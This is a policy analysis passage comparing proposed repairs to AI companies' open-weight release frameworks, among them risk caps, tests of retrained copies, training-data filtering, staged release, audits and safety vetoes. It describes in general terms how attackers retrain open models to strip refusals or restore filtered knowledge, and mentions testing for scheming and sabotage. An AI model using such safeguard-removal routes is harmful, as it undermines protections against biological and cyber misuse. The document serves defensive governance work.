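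The argument also conflicts with the one about marginal risk. To claim that a release adds little danger, a company has to measure the model's abilities and compare them with those of existing models, often with the same tests. Tests too crude to show that a model has crossed a limit are usually too crude to show that it adds little danger.

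## Which stronger designs have been proposed, and what would they cost?

Researchers and developers have proposed six main repairs to safety frameworks. Companies could adopt two of them now, outside audits and a veto for someone who does not run development, because neither needs new science. A cap on the total risk from open models would stop small increases from adding up, but nobody can yet measure that risk precisely enough to apply a cap well. The most promising repair for open weights is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, although the most detailed public evidence comes from small models.

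| Defect | Proposed repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small increases in risk add up over many releases | Cap the total increase above a fixed baseline | Some models stay private although each would add little risk |
| Refusal rates describe only the unmodified model | Judge the model after retraining it for harm | Expert staff, and fewer open releases |
| Users can remove safeguards from the weights | Leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data | A model that is less useful to some scientists |
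| Nobody can recall published weights | Widen access in stages | Delay |
| Outsiders can't check the company's work | Require an outside audit | Delay, and access to confidential results |
| The executive in charge of development approves releases | Give someone else a veto | Some safe releases blocked or delayed |

### A cap on the total risk

A cap needs a fixed baseline and a limit. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks, including Meta's, with international risk management standards. It recommends that companies that rely on marginal risk define it, state the baseline, and explain how they chose their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25 percent on this. If a company stated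 its maximum, outsiders would notice when it raised the figure.

Developers could combine these ideas by capping the total risk from all open models. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a group has a 2 percent chance of carrying out an attack without AI and a 10 percent chance with existing open models, and each new release adds 3 percentage points. A rule against adding more than 5 points at a time allows all six releases. If the developers instead agreed to keep the chance within 15 points of the no-AI level, it could not exceed 17 percent.

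| Situation | Chance of success | Total above no AI | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open models | 10% | 8 points | |
| With release 1 | 13% | 11 points | Allowed |
| With release 2 | 16% | 14 points | Allowed |
| With release 3 | 19% | 17 points | Blocked |

The chance of a successful attack stays at 16 percent instead of climbing to 28.

The main objection is that nobody can measure these probabilities well. A company can't ask volunteers to attempt a biological attack, so it has to give them harmless laboratory tasks and guess how far the results carry over. Even if the tasks were a perfect substitute, the studies would have to be large. If researchers gave 100 people the third model and another 100 no AI, and 19 succeeded with the model and 2 without it, the measured difference would be 17 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The true figure could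 be well below the cap or far above it.

The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose each study measures the true chances exactly, with the same 100 people in each group. If developers must show that the total is below the cap even at the top of the margin of error, the rule blocks the first release. If critics must show that it is above the cap even at the bottom, the rule allows five releases and blocks the sixth.

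The cap also blocks a developer for risk that others created. The third developer adds as much as each of the first two, and existing models had used up 8 of the 15 points before any of them began. Each developer would have a reason to publish quickly, before the others used up the remaining points. A rival that ignored the cap could use up all of them, and only the companies that respected the cap would be blocked. The reply is that the chance of an attack depends on the total, whoever contributed to it. But a single company can't make such a rule fair, because only a government or a joint agreement could divide the remaining points among developers.

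A blocked model could be released later. If better screening of DNA orders lowered the chance of an attack from 16 to 12 percent, releasing the model would raise it to 15 percent, which the cap would allow.

### Judging the retrained model

A developer could base its release decision on tests of a copy it has retrained for harm, as Wallace and colleagues did for OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, proposes that all developers report test results from before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what the model could do if the safeguards failed. They may still understate the risk of an open model, because attackers can also teach it new skills.

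Meta could adopt a strict version with a small change to its April 2026 framework. The company already promises to retrain a model in this way before publishing the weights, but it can still count safeguards towards a lower rating. Under the strict version, Meta would rate the retrained copy and withhold the weights if that copy reached the high level, however often the official version refused harmful requests.

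Lost releases would be a bigger burden on Meta than the testing the rule requires. Meta might have had to keep Muse Spark Open private, given its earlier ratings of the Muse Spark family. It would also have to make a deliberately dangerous copy of each model and guard it.

A critic could object that the result depends on how hard the testers try. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists as an open question how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data and effort. A framework could at least set a minimum budget and number of training steps, so that testers could not stop as soon as they got a reassuring result.

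### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning harmful information, rather than rely on refusal training, which teaches the model to withhold what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text without documents related to biological threats.

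The researchers built the filter in two steps. First, they used an AI model to list key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents about dangerous biology, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. A smaller AI model then checked the flagged documents and kept those it rated harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, they used the second step in the final phase and removed 5.0 percent of the documents there.

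Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips. At the earlier assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $5,800.

The team tested the models with questions about subjects such as virology, which stand in for dangerous knowledge. The team first had to clean up the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent. On a harder version, in which a model could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

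The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the same subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly removed those other protections, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. Since many people retrain open models for harmless purposes, filtering would therefore also help prevent them from removing protections by accident.

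These results are much better than those for refusals, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $100 at the same price. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, because the wider collection of documents and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make. But once one attacker has assembled such data, others can copy it. A developer that filters its data must also protect the sorted collection of worrying documents this produces. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs.

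A filtered model can still use harmful information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can already find the right papers gains less from a model. That is true of an expert, but a beginner who has the papers and can't follow them might still gain a great deal.

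Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise knowledge from a few documents to help with a pathogen, but doesn't need such knowledge to be rude or deceptive. If so, filtering would do little to prevent loss of control. It would probably also do less to prevent hacking than biological misuse, because hacking builds on ordinary programming skills that no developer would want to remove.

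#### Would it work on a large model?

Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so the results may not apply to it. One reader replied to an online post by O'Brien that a truly intelligent model could work out the dangerous parts from general chemistry and biology. O'Brien noted that the positive results were hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI.

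Later work offers some evidence against the reader's objection. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual fragments of text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless test case and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered data needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level in medicine. The trend is encouraging, but Muse Spark Open is about 450 times that size, and a model that large may be able to infer facts that a small one has to memorize.

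Filtering also makes models less useful to legitimate scientists. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology as an attacker, and once the weights are public, the developer can't restore it for only one of them. Anthropic, which has filtered information about weapons out of training data in its own research, calls the method "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities. The company has also shown that a developer can confine such knowledge to a removable part of the weights. An open-weight developer could publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to vetted biologists on its own servers. It would first have to show that retraining does not easily restore the removed knowledge.

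Another drawback of filtering is that Meta must do it before the main training begins, whereas it can add refusal training in the last weeks before a launch. If Meta discovers a danger after training has begun, it must either train a new model or fall back on weaker methods. A framework that relied on filtering would therefore have to make the company decide before training whether it might publish the weights.

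### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines Lab published a policy on July 31, 2026 that combines staged release with tests of retrained models. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the organizations and researchers who would have to defend against its misuse are ready.

To answer the question about the model, the company looks at which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It calls safety testing an imperfect but essential substitute for knowing what a model can do in the real world. It is also studying whether developers can reduce a model's dangerous specialized knowledge through filtering or later training, but doesn't consider this an established solution.

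A ready ecosystem requires organizations to fix their software early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers to develop ways for AI to strengthen defenses at scale. Defenders need capable models to do this work, but each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines therefore plans to widen access in stages. It can offer a model on its own servers and monitor its use, let customers retrain it there, or give vetted defenders access.

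The question about the ecosystem is a useful addition to a framework, because a model that is too dangerous to publish today may be acceptable once defenses improve. It is also the harder question to answer, and Thinking Machines does not appear to have published a measurable test of readiness. For a model that is good at hacking, one test might be whether the makers of the main operating systems have already fixed the flaws it can find. There is no obvious test for biology that is equally simple.

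### How the company assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines has applied its approach to two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Besides retraining both to bring out their worst abilities, it relied on two other sets of tests:

- Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could put it to use. They also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, in text, images and sound.
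- Four outside organizations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behavior, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognized tests.

The company's main test was whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond existing open models. Under that test, it should have stopped the release if it had found that a retrained Inkling gave attackers abilities clearly beyond those of other open models, or that Inkling made existing dangerous abilities much easier to use, but it found neither.

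Evidence that Inkling was dangerous would not have been enough by itself, since other open models might have been equally dangerous. Thinking Machines also does not appear to have said how large an increase in danger would be material. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance how they would respond to each result, including by withholding a release, but Thinking Machines has done this only in general terms. Because it compares its models with existing open ones, the baseline also rises with each release. A cumulative cap would fix this.

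The published scores support the company's view that Inkling was not ahead of its open rivals. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of complex command-line work, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 percent. On a test of resistance to manipulative requests, Inkling scored 78.0 percent, about the same as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The other four open models in the comparison scored between 36.0 and 71.3 percent, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0 percent.

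That second score is for the official version. The company also tested variants whose refusals it had suppressed, which are closer to what an attacker would use, but its model card doesn't give their scores. Readers therefore have to trust Thinking Machines on the most important result, as they have to trust Meta on parts of its ratings. The software developer Simon Willison found Thinking Machines' card much shorter than those he expects from American AI companies.

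Outsiders could not have held Thinking Machines to its policy for either model, because the company did not publish the policy until July 31. It released Inkling on July 15 and, according to its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), Inkling-Small on July 30.

### A staged release in practice

The next model was a better test. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 5, 2026), Thinking Machines cited its policy and offered the model only through Tinker, its own service for running and retraining models. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Whether it kept to that schedule is unconfirmed.

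Inkling 2 Small was a more consequential release than its predecessors. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it 31 points on a general ability index, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. The finding that the first Inkling models added little risk is therefore weak evidence about the risk from this one.

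This stage had advantages over immediate publication. While the weights stayed private, Thinking Machines could monitor the model's users, close accounts and correct mistakes. The delay also cost the company little because it could sell access in the meantime. It would cost a university with no hosting service more.

But a week is very little time for defenders to prepare. The company also put pressure on itself by announcing when it intended to publish before the testers had finished, much as Meta did in August with Muse Spark 1.2. Stages reduce risk only if the company is willing to stop between them. A stronger policy would base the length of each stage on what defenders have to do, and announce a release date for the weights only after the tests.

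### Outside audits

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies set clear triggers for consulting outside experts and commit in advance to how much those experts will do. Meta's April framework lets the company consult them "where appropriate". A firmer rule might require an audit whenever Meta plans to publish the weights of a model it rated high before safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues also want companies to publish their risk assessments under clear rules about what they may redact, which would make it harder to withhold an unwelcome finding by citing security in general terms.

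An outside review may cover a developer's tests without covering its decision to release. METR (2025), one of the reviewers of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, examined whether OpenAI's method could show that a retrained model reached the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, two of the three categories in OpenAI's framework. METR says it did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Such a review can greatly improve the evidence, but the company still decides what to do with it.

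A full audit would cost more. The auditor would need confidential test results, including descriptions of dangerous abilities, and enough time before the release to act on them. A large company would spend little on the audit compared with training, but a delay of several weeks could matter when competitors release models every month.

The main objection to audits is that an auditor can only check the rules a company has written. At NVIDIA, an auditor could confirm only that staff had calculated the hazard scores, because the framework sets no score that forbids a release. At Meta, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the 75 percent hacking test correctly, but would struggle to decide whether a model was a "material factor" in an attack. Audits are therefore most useful for a company that already has clear thresholds.

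### A veto outside development

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that AI companies separate the managers who handle a risk from the people who oversee those managers, in line with risk management standards. At Meta, the chief AI officer has both roles.

More people see safety decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Meta, but they may not be able to stop them. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together decided whether some safety measures were sufficient. They had to share their plans with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. OpenAI gave a board committee a role in overseeing safety. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in most frameworks who has the final say or a veto.

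Meta could give its Director of Alignment and Risk a real veto by requiring the director's agreement to every open-weight release and having the director report to the board instead of the chief AI officer. The director could block a release but not order one. This would cost almost nothing. The board review that Zuckerberg proposed in August 2026 would serve the same purpose if it took place before each release and the board could block the release.

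Defenders of the present arrangement can object that a director with a veto would be too cautious. The director would take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful model, so refusing would often be safer for the director's career. Meta could reduce this problem by limiting the veto to the release of weights for models rated high risk before safeguards are applied, and by requiring written reasons that the developers could answer with new tests.

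Critics have the opposite worry, that the veto would have no effect in practice. Zuckerberg can effectively choose the board, and the board could replace a director who refused too often. A fixed term would help, as would a duty to tell the public when the board removes the director or overrides a refusal. Ziosi and colleagues note that little guidance exists on how to divide responsibility in companies for which AI is one product among many. Meta is such a company, so its board would have to work out much of the arrangement itself.
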